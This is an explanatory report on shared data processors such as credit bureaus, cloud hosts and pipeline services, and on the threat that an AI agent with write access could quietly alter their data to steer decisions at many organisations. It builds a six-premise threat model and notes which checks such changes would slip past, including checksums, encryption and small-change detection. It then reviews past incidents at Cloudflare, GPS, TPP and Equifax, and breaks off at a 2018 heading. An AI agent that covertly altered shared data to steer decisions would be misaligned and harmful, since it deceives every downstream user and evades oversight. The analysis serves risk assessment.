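# Shared data processing and AI influence over many organisations

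## What shared data processing is, and the claim about AI agents

Shared data processing is an arrangement in which many organisations rely on one supplier to collect, transform, calculate or transmit the data they use. The supplier, which can be an organisation or a system, is called a shared data processor. Examples include credit bureaus, financial-data vendors, payment networks and weather services. A bank or an insurer buys finished numbers that it often has no means of producing itself. The arrangement saves money, because customers split the cost of work that each would otherwise do alone, and it makes their figures comparable. However, a wrong value at the supplier can reach all of the customers at once.

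AI agents are AI models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision of each step. They can take over parts of this work, such as writing code, repairing files and running queries. This raises the question of whether an agent with access to a shared data processor could alter the data slightly, by mistake or on purpose, and so influence decisions in organisations that never dealt with the agent.

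### One number through a pipeline

A data pipeline is the chain of automated steps that moves data from its source to the people or programs that use it. Take an invented supplier of credit scores that serves 500 lenders. (The same supplier returns in later sections, with calculations of how far a small change could go.)

The pipeline begins with collection, in which the lenders send the supplier monthly files on their customers' accounts. One borrower, for example, owes $1,200 on a credit card with a $4,000 limit, and her bank includes both figures in its file along with several hundred thousand others. A program then cleans the data by matching each record to a person, putting dates into one format, removing duplicates, and filling or flagging gaps. Because the borrower moved in the spring, a matching rule determines whether records with her old and new addresses belong to the same person.

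The next step is calculation. Her balance is 30% of her limit. A formula combines that percentage with her payment record and the age of her accounts to produce a score of 662. The supplier stores the score in a database with the date and the version of the formula. In June she applies for a car loan at a lender she has never used. The lender's system requests her score, and the supplier's system sends it over an encrypted connection. In the last step, the decision, the lender's rule approves applicants at 660 or above, so she gets the loan without anyone at the lender having seen the $1,200.

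People who build pipelines call the earlier steps upstream and the later ones downstream. The car lender is downstream of the supplier, and the supplier is downstream of the borrower's bank. An organisation can be both, like the 500 lenders, which send in raw records and buy back scores.

How many scores an error affects depends on where it enters. If the bank mistypes the balance, one borrower's score is wrong. A faulty matching rule can distort the score of everyone who has moved house. A changed weight in the formula shifts scores for all 500 lenders. A change made at delivery could affect only the scores going to a single lender, while the supplier's own database stayed correct.

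Errors also differ in how easily they are noticed. If the cleaning program crashes, deliveries stop and the lenders call, which makes it a loud failure. A score of 655 in place of 662 is silent corruption, a wrong value that causes no error message and looks plausible to its users. The lender refuses the borrower's car loan and sees nothing unusual about the refusal.

### Integrity, accuracy and provenance

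Data has integrity if nobody has changed it without authorisation. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists four official definitions of *data integrity*, and all four use the word "unauthorized". One specifies that integrity covers data in storage, during processing and in transit. Another also covers accidental changes.

Data is accurate if it matches the facts it describes, which is a different property from integrity. Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007), a reference work for people who write internet standards, uses "data integrity" for the constancy of values. The term does not cover the information the values represent or the trustworthiness of whoever supplied them. The glossary has a separate term for accuracy, "correctness integrity", but describes it as neither well known nor precisely defined.

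Suppose a clerk at the borrower's bank posts another customer's missed payment to her account. The bank sends the file to the supplier, which stores it securely and unchanged for years. A checksum, which is a short value that is calculated from data and changes when the data does, would match at every step even though the record is false. Conversely, if an intruder breaks into the database and removes the missed payment, the record becomes accurate but loses its integrity.

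Provenance is the record of where data came from and what each step did to it. In the clerk's case, it would show that the record of the missed payment came from the bank on a certain date. An investigator would then know whom to ask, but not whether the bank's record was correct.

### AI agents and write access

Definitions of an AI agent vary, but most include the same few properties. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agent products, defines agents by some combination of autonomy (the system works with minimal human oversight), goal complexity (it breaks a broad objective into smaller ones) and interaction with its environment through tools. Tools matter most for a data supplier, because a chatbot without them can explain credit scores to a customer but cannot change the database, however capable it is.

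The glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, uses "action space" to mean everything an agent can reach: its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. The important division within that space is between read access and write access, which is permission to change data or the code that produces it.

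*How are AI agents used?* (2026) makes a similar division among 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. It separates perception tools, which read data, and reasoning tools, which analyse it, from action tools, which directly modify something outside the model. Most of the action tools supported medium-stakes tasks such as editing files, and some handled financial transactions. Because the researchers monitored public repositories, their count shows what tools exist but gives little evidence of what data suppliers let agents do with them.

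Software development accounted for 67% of those tools and 90% of the downloads. This matters for shared data because an agent that can edit the code for a scoring formula can change every score the supplier sells, even if it never opens a customer's record. An agent with read-only permission can also effectively write to the database if another program copies the agent's output into it without a check.

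### What control of a hub allows

In related work, political scientists have studied what a government gains from authority over the central points of a network. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, describe networks as nodes joined by ties, and call a node with far more ties than the others a hub. They argue that hubs form partly because newcomers tend to attach to nodes that already have many ties, and because some services become more valuable to each user as others join. Once a hub exists, a rival has to persuade many customers to switch together.

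Their account of SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international transfers, shows how strongly organisations are drawn to a shared hub. In the 1970s First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, was promoting its own messaging system. A group of European and American banks worried about depending on it, so they built SWIFT as a cooperative alternative. By 2016 SWIFT linked some 11,000 institutions and had become a hub itself.

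Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected several competing hubs, with inequalities between them shrinking over time. Farrell and Newman argue that the main economic networks have instead become more unequal.

In their account, authority over a hub can give a state two powers. It can observe what passes through the hub, which they call the "panopticon effect" after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building whose occupants a few people can watch. It can also cut others off, which they call the "chokepoint effect". To use either power, a state needs legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that permit the action. They argue that the United States and its allies could use both powers over SWIFT, but that the United States could only watch internet communications, because it had no institutions for demanding that other countries lose access.

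Altering what passes through the hub would be a third power, which Farrell and Newman do not propose. At the credit-score supplier, the panopticon would be knowing who is applying for loans and where, and the chokepoint would be leaving a lender without scores. Alteration would be changing a score of 662 so that it reaches the lender as 655. Write access here plays the role that jurisdiction plays for a state.

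The third power is an old idea in security engineering. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, Rescorla and Korver (2003) describe the usual assumption that an attacker on the internet who controls the channel between two computers can read any message on it, and can also remove, change or forge messages undetectably. Engineers designed much of today's encryption with that attacker in mind. But Rescorla and Korver also assume that the two computers themselves have not been compromised, and they call protection "extraordinarily difficult" when one has. A shared data processor runs one of those computers, so when the supplier's own system sends 655, encryption does not help, because the lender receives exactly what the supplier sent.

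Alteration also has a weakness that limits how large and frequent the changes can be, since it works only while customers trust the data. The chokepoint doesn't have this weakness. Its force comes from the threat of losing access, which a lender would notice within minutes.

### Two warnings about changed data

James Clapper, then US director of national intelligence, raised the possibility of such attacks in *Worldwide Cyber Threats*, a written statement to the House intelligence committee on 10 September 2015 (Clapper, 2015). He wrote that most public discussion concerned confidentiality, which spies undermine by stealing information, and availability, which attackers undermine by deleting information or blocking access to it. In the future, he added, "we might also see more" operations that change information instead. Officials, executives and investors would then make bad decisions because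 they could not trust the information they received.

Clapper's confidence grew quickly. According to Defense Daily, he told the committee in person that he believed such operations would increase. By February 2016, the annual US threat assessment, which Bruce Schneier excerpted in *The 2016 National Threat Assessment* (2016), had replaced the written statement's "might" with "almost certainly". It listed influence over decisions among the aims, and described Chinese military doctrine as including modifying stored data and transmitting false data "to induce errors and miscalculation in decisionmaking".

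Clapper qualified the 2015 statement by saying that an operation against the integrity of information would have to overcome the checks that institutions already have, such as the monitoring and clearing of financial markets.

Criminals still steal data, despite the predicted shift to changing it. Canadian Underwriter (2026) reported figures from Resilience, a cyber-risk company, on attacks in which criminals extort money without encrypting anything, typically by stealing data and threatening to publish it. These attacks made up 49% of the total in the first half of 2025 and 65% in the second. This is some evidence against a general shift. It is weaker evidence about quiet alteration, particularly by states, because extortionists have to contact their victims, while victims of altered data may never learn of it.

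Schneier, a writer on computer security, makes the broader case in *The Age of Integrity* (2025), where he uses integrity in two senses. Narrowly, it means nobody has tampered with the data. Broadly, it means the data is correct from collection until deletion, so even an innocent mistake counts as a breach. Clapper's statement also used the broad sense when it defined integrity as "accuracy and reliability". One of the attacks Schneier lists is murdering someone by deleting an allergy from their medical record.

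According to a longer essay on his site, *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (2025), the web of the 1990s put availability first, and today's platforms put confidentiality first because personal data became valuable, while integrity "was largely lost along the way". One of its examples of a failure without an attacker is the $328 million Mars Climate Orbiter, which burned up in 1999 because Lockheed Martin's software calculated thrust in pound-seconds where NASA's navigation software expected newton-seconds. On this view, integrity matters more with AI agents because they act on the data they receive. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), also on Schneier's site, describes an agent as repeating a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, using observations it has no good reason to trust.

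The charge of neglect fits the broad sense better than the narrow one. Schneier points out that computers are full of primitive integrity measures, such as the checks that catch hard-drive errors and lost internet packets. These catch accidents in storage and transmission, but they don't check whether a value was right when an authorised person or program wrote it. It is harder to judge how badly the field neglects that second problem, because the essays argue from history and a list of incidents and do not measure the neglect.

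### The claim in six premises

The claim about AI agents is that an agent with write access to a shared data processor could steer the decisions of many organisations by subtly altering their data. To steer decisions is to move them in a chosen direction, as opposed to making them worse at random or stopping them. The claim rests on six premises:

1. A few processors serve many organisations.
2. Corrupted data spreads from those processors to the organisations downstream.
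3. Integrity controls pass changes made by an authorised writer.
4. Small changes escape notice.
5. AI agents make such changes, by error or by design.
6. The changes steer decisions.

Only the fifth premise is about AI. The others would matter just as much if the writer were a careless programmer or a bribed employee. The sixth can fail while the rest hold, and the result would still be serious, because lenders would refuse some sound borrowers and approve some unsound ones without anyone benefiting. A bug that lowers the score of everyone who has moved house falls between random damage and deliberate steering, because it pushes decisions in one direction that nobody chose.

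The fourth and sixth premises are in tension, because a smaller change is easier to miss but can alter fewer decisions. Losing seven points meant the borrower at 662 was refused her car loan, but it would make no difference to an applicant at 720.

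## How many organisations depend on the same data processors

A supplier's power over decisions depends on how many organisations receive its data, how many of their decisions use it, and how easily they could switch to another supplier or compare its figures with someone else's. Market shares measure revenue, so they are not enough to prove the first premise, that a few processors serve many organisations.

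Suppose the invented credit-score supplier's 500 lenders each handle 2,000 loan applications a month, or a million in all. If they use the score for only half the applications, because loan officers judge the rest from bank statements, it affects 500,000 decisions. If 100 of the lenders also buy a rival's score and compare the two, about 400,000 decisions still depend on the supplier alone. The supplier could therefore gain customers and still lose reach if enough existing customers began comparing its score with a rival's.

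Customers may be unable to switch providers when they need to. Cloudflare, a network company that estimates it serves about 20% of websites, had an outage in November 2025. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that many customers could not switch away during the outage because the control panel they needed was also down.

Suppliers work at four layers: cloud hosts, pipeline software, data suppliers and AI model providers. The layers differ most in who could change a number in a customer's table, such as the borrower's $1,200 balance.

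### Cloud hosts

Cloud hosts rent out computers and storage. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to figures from the market analysts Synergy Research Group that Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reported. The five largest hosts had these shares:

| Host | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 29% | 26% |
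| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

The three largest cloud providers have a combined market share of 61% in 2026. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reports 61% for the same three in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. Their combined share has barely changed, while Google has gained on Amazon.

Much computing still happens outside the three largest cloud hosts. An analyst at the research firm Omdia, cited in TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*, estimated that 36% of all workloads ran in the cloud in 2025 and another 36% ran on companies' own premises. If cloud workloads were divided among hosts in proportion to spending, which is a rough assumption, the three largest ran about 23% of all workloads.

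*Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025) used data from CyberCube, a cyber-risk analytics firm, to identify the suppliers of the 100 largest US banks. Five services were each connected to at least 95 of those banks: Amazon Web Services, Microsoft's Azure cloud, Microsoft's Exchange Online email, Cloudflare, and DigiCert, which issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. At most five banks had no connection to Amazon and at most five had none to Azure, so at least 90 were connected to both.

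A host with about a quarter of the spending can therefore have nearly every large bank as a customer. However, a bank connected to a host may keep its ledger there or only a marketing page. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that CyberCube's method of matching companies to suppliers also produces some false matches.

The host owns the machines, so its engineers, or an agent with their permissions, could in principle overwrite the data on them. Making a plausible change is much harder. An account balance of $1,200, for example, is stored in a database that the host's customer designed, often in encrypted form, and the host has no guide to which bytes represent it. An agent with this access could destroy the whole table far more easily than it could raise that one balance to $1,900.

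### Pipeline software

Companies use pipeline software to copy data from their systems into a warehouse, a central database for analysis, and to turn the raw records into usable tables. On June 1, 2026, two well-known suppliers, Fivetran and dbt Labs, completed a merger announced the previous October. Fivetran's product moves the data and dbt transforms it.

Fivetran says in a press release that the combined company serves more than 100,000 data teams, but in the closing notes it attributes more than 100,000 teams to dbt alone and "thousands of organizations" to Fivetran. In *dbt Labs + Fivetran*, dbt's founder, Handy, counted "well north of 10,000 customers" for the two companies combined. Part of the gap probably comes from dbt's free open-source version, which teams can use without becoming customers. A large company can also have several data teams.

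Handy wrote that most companies with cloud data infrastructure already used one or both products. Donald Farmer, a consultant quoted in TechTarget's *Fivetran, DBT Labs complete merger to form data layer for AI*, said that the two companies shared many customers before they merged. If so, the merger mainly put two consecutive steps of the same organisations' pipelines under one company, rather than adding many organisations.

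The two steps give a supplier different powers. With dbt, a customer's analysts write each transformation as a database query, and the software sends the queries in the right order to the customer's warehouse, which runs them. If the team runs dbt on its own computers, the records don't have to pass through dbt Labs. Fivetran's standard service, by contrast, reads new data from a source such as a lender's account system and writes it into the warehouse. Someone with write access to that service could change a balance from $1,200 to $1,900 on the way, and the warehouse would store the false balance like any other.

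Software that runs inside the customer's warehouse can still change through an update. If an agent working on dbt's code introduced a rounding error, every team that installed the new version would run it. The error would be easier to detect than one inside a hosted service, because outsiders can read open-source code and teams install updates at different times. Errors could also spread through packages of ready-made dbt code. Handy credits Fivetran with more than 100 such packages, which thousands of teams use. If one of them contains a formula for monthly revenue, a single edit to that formula can change the revenue figures of every company that installs the update.

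Alongside the merger, the company released a test version of dbt Wizard, an AI agent that helps customers write, reorganise and debug their transformations. It works on one customer's project at a time, but a flaw in it could recur in many customers' projects.

Other pipeline companies are combining. Salesforce now owns Informatica, IBM has bought Confluent and SAP has bought Dremio. According to IDC research cited by TechTarget, 97% of organisations want fewer data-management products but only 12% want a single supplier. Fivetran also plans to become the steward of Great Expectations, a widely used open-source tool for testing data. A customer could then depend on one company to move its data, transform it and maintain the software that checks the result, though the customer would still choose the tests.

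### Data suppliers

Data suppliers sell the data itself. A bank can host its own database and write all its own transformations, but it still relies on a credit bureau to learn what an applicant owes elsewhere. Three bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, cover the whole United States. A bureau knows what every field means and which lender will receive it, so a person or agent with write access could choose which borrower's record to change, which field, and by how much. A lender could compare reports from two bureaus, but both may have received the balance from the same bank.

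Suppliers of market data also supply one another. The asset manager BlackRock has announced that data from Preqin, its private-markets data firm, is available through Workspace, a service run by the London Stock Exchange's parent company, LSEG. An analyst who uses Workspace to check a Preqin figure may therefore be checking it against Preqin's own data.

BlackRock also runs Aladdin, a risk platform that it built for itself and now sells to other investors. Aladdin estimates, for example, how much a client's holdings would lose if interest rates rose. BlackRock advertises 5,000 risk factors and 300 measures of risk and exposure reviewed daily. According to Institutional Investor, more than 1,000 organisations used the platform for some or all of their investment process in about 2023.

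The assets that all clients track on Aladdin had passed $20 trillion by about 2020, according to Finadium, a financial news site that summarised a Financial Times report. This total is separate from BlackRock's own assets under management, which reached $15.3 trillion in the second quarter of 2026 (Almazora, 2026, *BlackRock's rides to record $15.3 trillion in assets*). Funds Society reported that BlackRock's revenue from technology services and subscriptions rose 13% in the year to the same quarter, as clients moved to fewer, more integrated platforms. BlackRock is also building AI into the whole of Aladdin.

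The phrase "some or all" leaves the second part of reach, the number of decisions, almost unknown. Aladdin does not tell managers what to buy or sell. BlackRock warns that the calculations depend on assumptions and on clients' own inputs, and that clients are solely responsible for their decisions. But clients may be unable to check the numbers behind those decisions. A risk manager who sees a possible loss of 4% might leave a portfolio alone, when the correct figure of 5% would have led to a sale. The manager would need a second model to discover the error.

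Leaving Aladdin, which BlackRock describes as the "backbone of an asset manager's investment process", would also be expensive. In the Financial Times report, Jon Little, a former BNY Mellon executive, complained that regulators seemed reluctant to supervise such suppliers directly, though some have since written rules for critical ones. Clients have one protection, which is that BlackRock manages its own portfolios with Aladdin, so its staff have a strong reason to find any error that affects everyone. They would be less likely to notice a change to one client's figures.

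### AI model providers

A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI runs the models that power other companies' agents. The provider doesn't usually hold the customer's table. The agent edits the table with permissions the customer has granted, and the provider's model determines each edit. If the provider retrained a model badly, agents at many customers could start making the same mistake once they moved to the new version.

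Haranas reports that SpaceX, which bought the model developer xAI in 2026, had a 3% share of cloud infrastructure spending in the third quarter, Anthropic 2% and OpenAI about 1%. These shares are a poor guide to how many organisations use each company's models, because they compare model developers with sellers of computing power. Spending by a customer that uses a model through Amazon's cloud may also be counted as Amazon's revenue. The first premise depends on how many shared data processors give one provider's model write access, which spending figures do not measure.

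Switching is easier at the model layer than at the others, at least in principle. A developer can often connect an agent to a different model by changing a few lines of code, or give two models the same task and compare the results. But a model can also affect the customers of the organisations that use it. If engineers at a credit bureau, a pipeline company and a risk platform all used one model to edit their code, its mistakes could reach the customers of all three.

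### When banks share a supplier

In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated what could happen to banks that share a supplier. They used 2018 records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks, which carried about $2.8 trillion a day. The five most active banks sent close to half of that.

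In their basic scenario, a cyberattack leaves one bank able to receive payments but unable to send any for a day, so other banks keep paying it and get nothing back. The researchers removed the attacked bank's outgoing payments from each day's records and recalculated how much every other bank would have held in reserve that evening. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves fell more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days. The standard deviation measures how much the reserves normally vary. A bank that averaged $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $1 billion, would be impaired below $8 billion.

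An attack on one of the five most active banks impaired 6% of the other institutions on average. These were mostly large and held 38% of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), lowered the estimate to 31% of the network.

The researchers then used regulators' lists of suppliers' customers to model an attack on a company that manages data and systems for several large and medium-sized banks. They assumed that all its clients would stop sending payments at the same time. On average, banks with 60% of assets became impaired. This figure appears to include the clients, so it isn't comparable with the 38%. If the attacked bank is also counted as impaired in the basic scenario, the range for that scenario is 22% to 55%, depending on which of the five banks is attacked.

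A supplier to small banks could also matter. On 23 of the 250 payment days in 2018, some group of banks with less than $10 billion in assets each could have impaired one of the top five banks by failing to pay. The smallest such group had 24 members on average, but half the time it had five or fewer. However, the researchers picked these groups knowing all of the day's payments, and a real supplier's clients would rarely match one.

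In all of these scenarios, the bank knows that something has failed. Eisenbach and colleagues consider attacks that corrupt a bank's data, but they assume the bank would stop making payments and rebuild its records, because nobody can reverse a Fedwire payment. That is plausible for a bank that has discovered the problem. A bank that hadn't noticed the corruption would keep making payments, perhaps in the wrong amounts, and the shortage of reserves that drives the results might never appear. The 60% figure therefore doesn't estimate the damage from altered data. The list of clients is still relevant, because it shows that one supplier can link banks that have no other close connection.

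According to the study, clients might monitor such a supplier poorly, because each has less incentive to do so when the others would share the benefit. Banks may also struggle to check their suppliers' suppliers at all. Still, a specialised company may protect small banks better than they could protect themselves.

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025), in *When It Rains, It Pours*, cite later research that found the main dynamics of their model in an actual attack on a US financial service provider. They add that no cyberattack has yet had truly systemic consequences for the US financial system.

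Chang and colleagues also simulated disasters at shared suppliers. Destructive malware at a cloud provider affected up to 90 of the 100 largest banks, while data theft at a leading e-commerce platform affected at most four. Their six costliest scenarios for banks all involved theft, destructive malware or ransomware, so these scenarios also do not measure the effect of quietly altering data.

### Does market share overstate the power to alter data?

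A critic could accept these numbers but deny that they measure power over content. Customers encrypt their data, hosts keep customers' data separate, and large organisations use several suppliers.

Encryption protects stored files well. If a customer encrypts a file with a key that the host lacks and adds a code that reveals tampering, the host can delete the file but cannot alter it undetected. The protection is weaker during calculation, because the customer's program normally has to decrypt the data in the host's memory, although some newer processors keep memory encrypted even then. Encryption does not help when a credit bureau or a risk platform changes its own results, as with the altered score of 655.

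Separating customers' accounts prevents one lender from editing another's table, and means an intruder has to break into accounts one at a time. It does much less to contain the supplier's own programs, because they work on every customer's data.

Using several suppliers can help or hurt. The 90 or more large banks connected to both Amazon and Microsoft do not necessarily calculate anything twice, because a bank might keep its email with one and its risk models with the other. If a balance travels from a credit bureau through a pipeline service to a cloud warehouse, the bank has three suppliers and three places where the balance could change. The bank gains a check on a figure only if two suppliers produce it independently and someone compares the results.

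The objection is therefore strongest against cloud hosts, whose market shares are the best documented, and weakest against data suppliers. The first premise is most convincing for data suppliers because they choose the numbers that customers receive. However, the evidence of their reach is also the thinnest. The count of 1,000 organisations on Aladdin is about three years old, and it does not show how many of those organisations' decisions would change if a risk figure changed.

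## How corrupted shared data has spread in the past

The second premise is that corrupted data spreads from shared processors to the organisations downstream. A supplier's reach matters only if its errors reach the organisations that use its data. Five incidents left enough official or first-hand evidence to test this premise. They involved a web-security network, the GPS satellite system, a medical software company, a credit bureau and a map supplier.

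Four of the five cases began with ordinary software mistakes and one with a human vandal, and none shows an AI agent at fault. In each case, though, the bad data came by the normal route, from people or programs with permission to send it, and an AI agent with write access would use the same route.

### Cloudflare's bot scores, 2025

Cloudflare's November 2025 outage left many customers unable to switch to another provider. The company sells a service that scores how likely each website request is to come from a bot. A machine-learning model calculates the score from a list of traits called features. A database query rebuilds the file containing this list every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends each new version to its whole network so that it can respond quickly when bots change tactics.

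Prince (2025) reports in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that engineers changed the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC so that users could see details of some underlying tables. The query that produced the file asked for the columns of a table by name but didn't specify the database. Before the change, it found one match. Afterwards, it also found the underlying copy, so it listed features more than once. The file grew from about 60 features to more than 200.

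At the time, Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its proxy, the software that handles requests to their websites, to a new one. The new version reserved memory for at most 200 features and crashed when the file exceeded that limit, so visitors saw an error page. The old version kept running without showing an error but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers with rules to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors, while customers that didn't use the score in their rules saw no effect.

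The file got through because Cloudflare's software checked files produced by Cloudflare less strictly than files from users. Prince promised to change this. The limit of 200 existed to save memory and stopped the bad file only incidentally. If the duplicates had brought the total to 150, the new version would presumably have loaded the file and used it to score traffic.

An automated test detected the crash at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors. Finding the cause took about two more hours. Because engineers were updating the database in stages, the query produced a good file on some runs and a bad one on others, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs outside the company's network, went down at the same time by coincidence, and staff suspected an attack. They sent out a good file at 14:30 and had restored every service by 17:06.

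Prince doesn't say how many customers received zero scores or when anyone noticed them. At 13:05 engineers moved two other services back to an older version of the proxy, because the fault did less harm there. This was a reasonable choice in an emergency, but it replaced an obvious failure with one that few people could see.

### GPS time, 2016

GPS satellites broadcast the time as well as the signals that receivers use to find their position. Phone networks and broadcasters use it to keep their equipment in step. GPS runs on its own time scale, which has no leap seconds, so the satellites also broadcast the numbers that a receiver needs to convert GPS time to UTC, the standard for civil time:

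difference = leap seconds + A0 + A1 × (time now − reference time)

A0 is a fixed correction and A1 is a rate of drift. On 25 January 2016, GPS satellites began to broadcast a flawed set of these numbers. *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly*, by Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues, compares them with the correct ones. A0 should have been a few billionths of a second, but the flawed value was −13.7 microseconds (millionths of a second), with a reference time of 11 May 2014. Over the 625 days since then, the drift term cancelled about 0.7 microseconds of the error, so a receiver that followed the formula was wrong by 13.0 microseconds.

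The error began when the US Air Force retired its oldest GPS satellite. According to *SVN 23* (Curry, 2016), a presentation from the British timing company Chronos Technology, the ground software took its reference week from the oldest satellite in the fleet. Operators had not removed the retired satellite from the software's list, and the software fell back to the start of GPS time in January 1980. Multiplying the drift rate by the 36 years since then gives about 14 microseconds, which is close to the broadcast figure, but Curry leaves the exact match an open question.

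Operators load new data onto each satellite about once a day. Over eight hours, these routine uploads put the flawed numbers on 15 satellites, half of the fleet. The last of them began broadcasting the numbers at 07:46 UTC on 26 January, three minutes before the Air Force verified that users had a problem. The final flawed broadcast ended at 13:11.

Nothing at the control station had raised an alarm. Receivers could have rejected the numbers, because under the GPS specification each set is valid for about six days, and this one had expired in May 2014. Many did, and receivers everywhere on Earth could always pick up at least one correct set, but some used the flawed numbers. Kovach and colleagues propose a rule for choosing among sets by date, but they acknowledge that it would not catch wrong values with a plausible date. Someone who altered the numbers on purpose would presumably give them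 a plausible date, so the rule would miss those too.

Yao, Lombardi and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks*, put the number of clocks in error at "many thousands". Navigation was unaffected. Among the 11 telecoms and transport customers that Curry lists, the consequences depended mostly on what other time sources they had. One global phone network generated nearly 2,500 alarms, and about 40 pieces of its equipment had no backup signal and had to run on their internal clocks. A British mobile operator with backup feeds and its own atomic clocks had no trouble. The error also disturbed the BBC's digital radio broadcasts, because neighbouring transmitters interfere with each other when they are not synchronised.

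Users noticed the fault before the operators did. Chronos logged its first alarm at 00:21, 55 minutes after the first flawed broadcast. At the Metsähovi observatory in Finland, a monitoring program reported that the observatory's primary atomic clock was wrong by 13 microseconds. Its programmers had assumed that GPS was right and had written it to look for faults in the clock. Mujunen, Aatrokoski and colleagues (2016) recount in *GPS Time Disruptions on 26-Jan-2016* that staff saw that this clock and a secondary one were both steady, while three of the observatory's four GPS receivers jumped at different times. An observatory with only a GPS receiver could not have made this comparison. The staff then asked partner observatories around the world, and most had seen the same jumps.

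### Heart-risk scores, 2009 to 2016

Doctors in England use a formula called QRISK2 to estimate a patient's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. The company TPP built it into SystmOne, a records system that about 2,600 practices used. In April 2016 TPP found that the built-in calculator was misreading patients' records.

The records store diagnoses and other facts as codes. QRISK2 and SystmOne used different coding systems, so TPP had to match the codes. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's explanation that some codes were missing before the company integrated the calculator, and that mistakes in the matching made this worse. If a condition that raises the risk had no matching code, for example, the calculator would leave it out and return a percentage that was too low but still plausible.

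The formula was correct, so testing it would have found no error. Geddes explained in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to the practices, that the error occurred only when SystmOne filled in the calculator from a patient's record or used the scores to search for patients. A doctor who cleared the form and typed in the details by hand got the right score, as did anyone who used the online version, but few doctors had a reason to do the calculation twice.

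Geddes wrote that scores as far back as 2009 might be wrong. TPP reported the fault itself, though the letter doesn't explain how the company found it after seven years. According to Management in Practice, the medicines regulator heard about the fault on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May.

TPP estimated that the error affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 per practice. The average change in score was small, but doctors compare the score with a threshold when deciding whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. National guidance recommended a threshold of 20% ten-year risk until 2014, and 10% after that. A doctor might therefore not have offered statins to a patient whose true risk was 10.4% but whose displayed risk was 9.6%.

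It is unclear how many treatments the error changed. TPP expected that only a "handful" of patients would need to see their doctor again. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, reported that practices were receiving lists of around 20 patients per partner who might need to start or stop statins. Both could be true, because doctors could settle many cases from the records or by phone. The regulator, MHRA (2016), considered the overall risk to patients low.

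Even a full review could not give an exact count, because TPP recalculated the scores from current records, and some patients had crossed a threshold because they had aged or become sicker since their first assessment. Patients already taking statins after a decision made with the faulty score were harder still to assess, since the drug had lowered their cholesterol and therefore their recalculated score. Geddes's letter advised doctors to tell these patients that nobody knew what their correct untreated score would be.

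### Equifax's credit scores, 2022

On 17 March 2022 the credit bureau Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. The CFPB, the US regulator of consumer finance, found in its *Consent Order* (2025) that the company had put "test code" into live use. Some inputs that depended on the current date, such as whether a customer had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, now used a fixed date instead. Scoring formulas such as FICO's then ran as designed on the wrong inputs.

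People could not have protected themselves from this error in the usual way, by reading their credit report and disputing mistakes. According to Equifax (2022), the error did not change the reports, so someone who checked hers would have found every account and payment correct even though lenders received a wrong score.

The error also spread beyond Equifax's calculations. The company sells some of the inputs separately, and Equifax acknowledged in a second statement (2022) that some lenders had used the data to create their own scores. A lender that used its own formula to avoid depending on Equifax's score could still have received the same error.

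Equifax sent wrong scores to lenders including JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Ally, according to Money's *Credit Score Snafu*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers* reported that the mortgage agency Freddie Mac told its clients that about 12% of the scores Equifax released in the period might be incorrect. A $100 million settlement of the resulting lawsuit covers about 4 million people, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported.

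Most of the changes were small. The CFPB's order cites Equifax's analysis, in which more than 600,000 people lost at least 10 points and 139,000 of them lost at least 25. Equifax said publicly that fewer than 300,000 people had a shift of 25 points or more. The two figures can both be correct if many of the large shifts were upward.

Equifax said that only a small number of people may have received a different credit decision. The regulator, the CFPB, wrote that thousands may have been offered less favourable terms, which would include people who got their loan at a higher interest rate. The settlement doesn't resolve this disagreement. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), filed with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, covers anyone for whom Equifax reported a wrong score or input to a third party, whether or not the lender's decision changed. Equifax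 admitted no liability. The court gave preliminary approval on 17 August 2026, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026).

Equifax says it found the error itself and fixed it on 6 April, though the CFPB dates the fix to 8 April. Lenders may have learned of the error later. At a conference in June, the chief executive said the company had been working with customers on the effects for "five or six weeks", which means that work began between late April and late May. The company confirmed the error publicly in August, long after many of the borrowers would have signed for their loans or gone elsewhere.

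### A vandalised map, 2018

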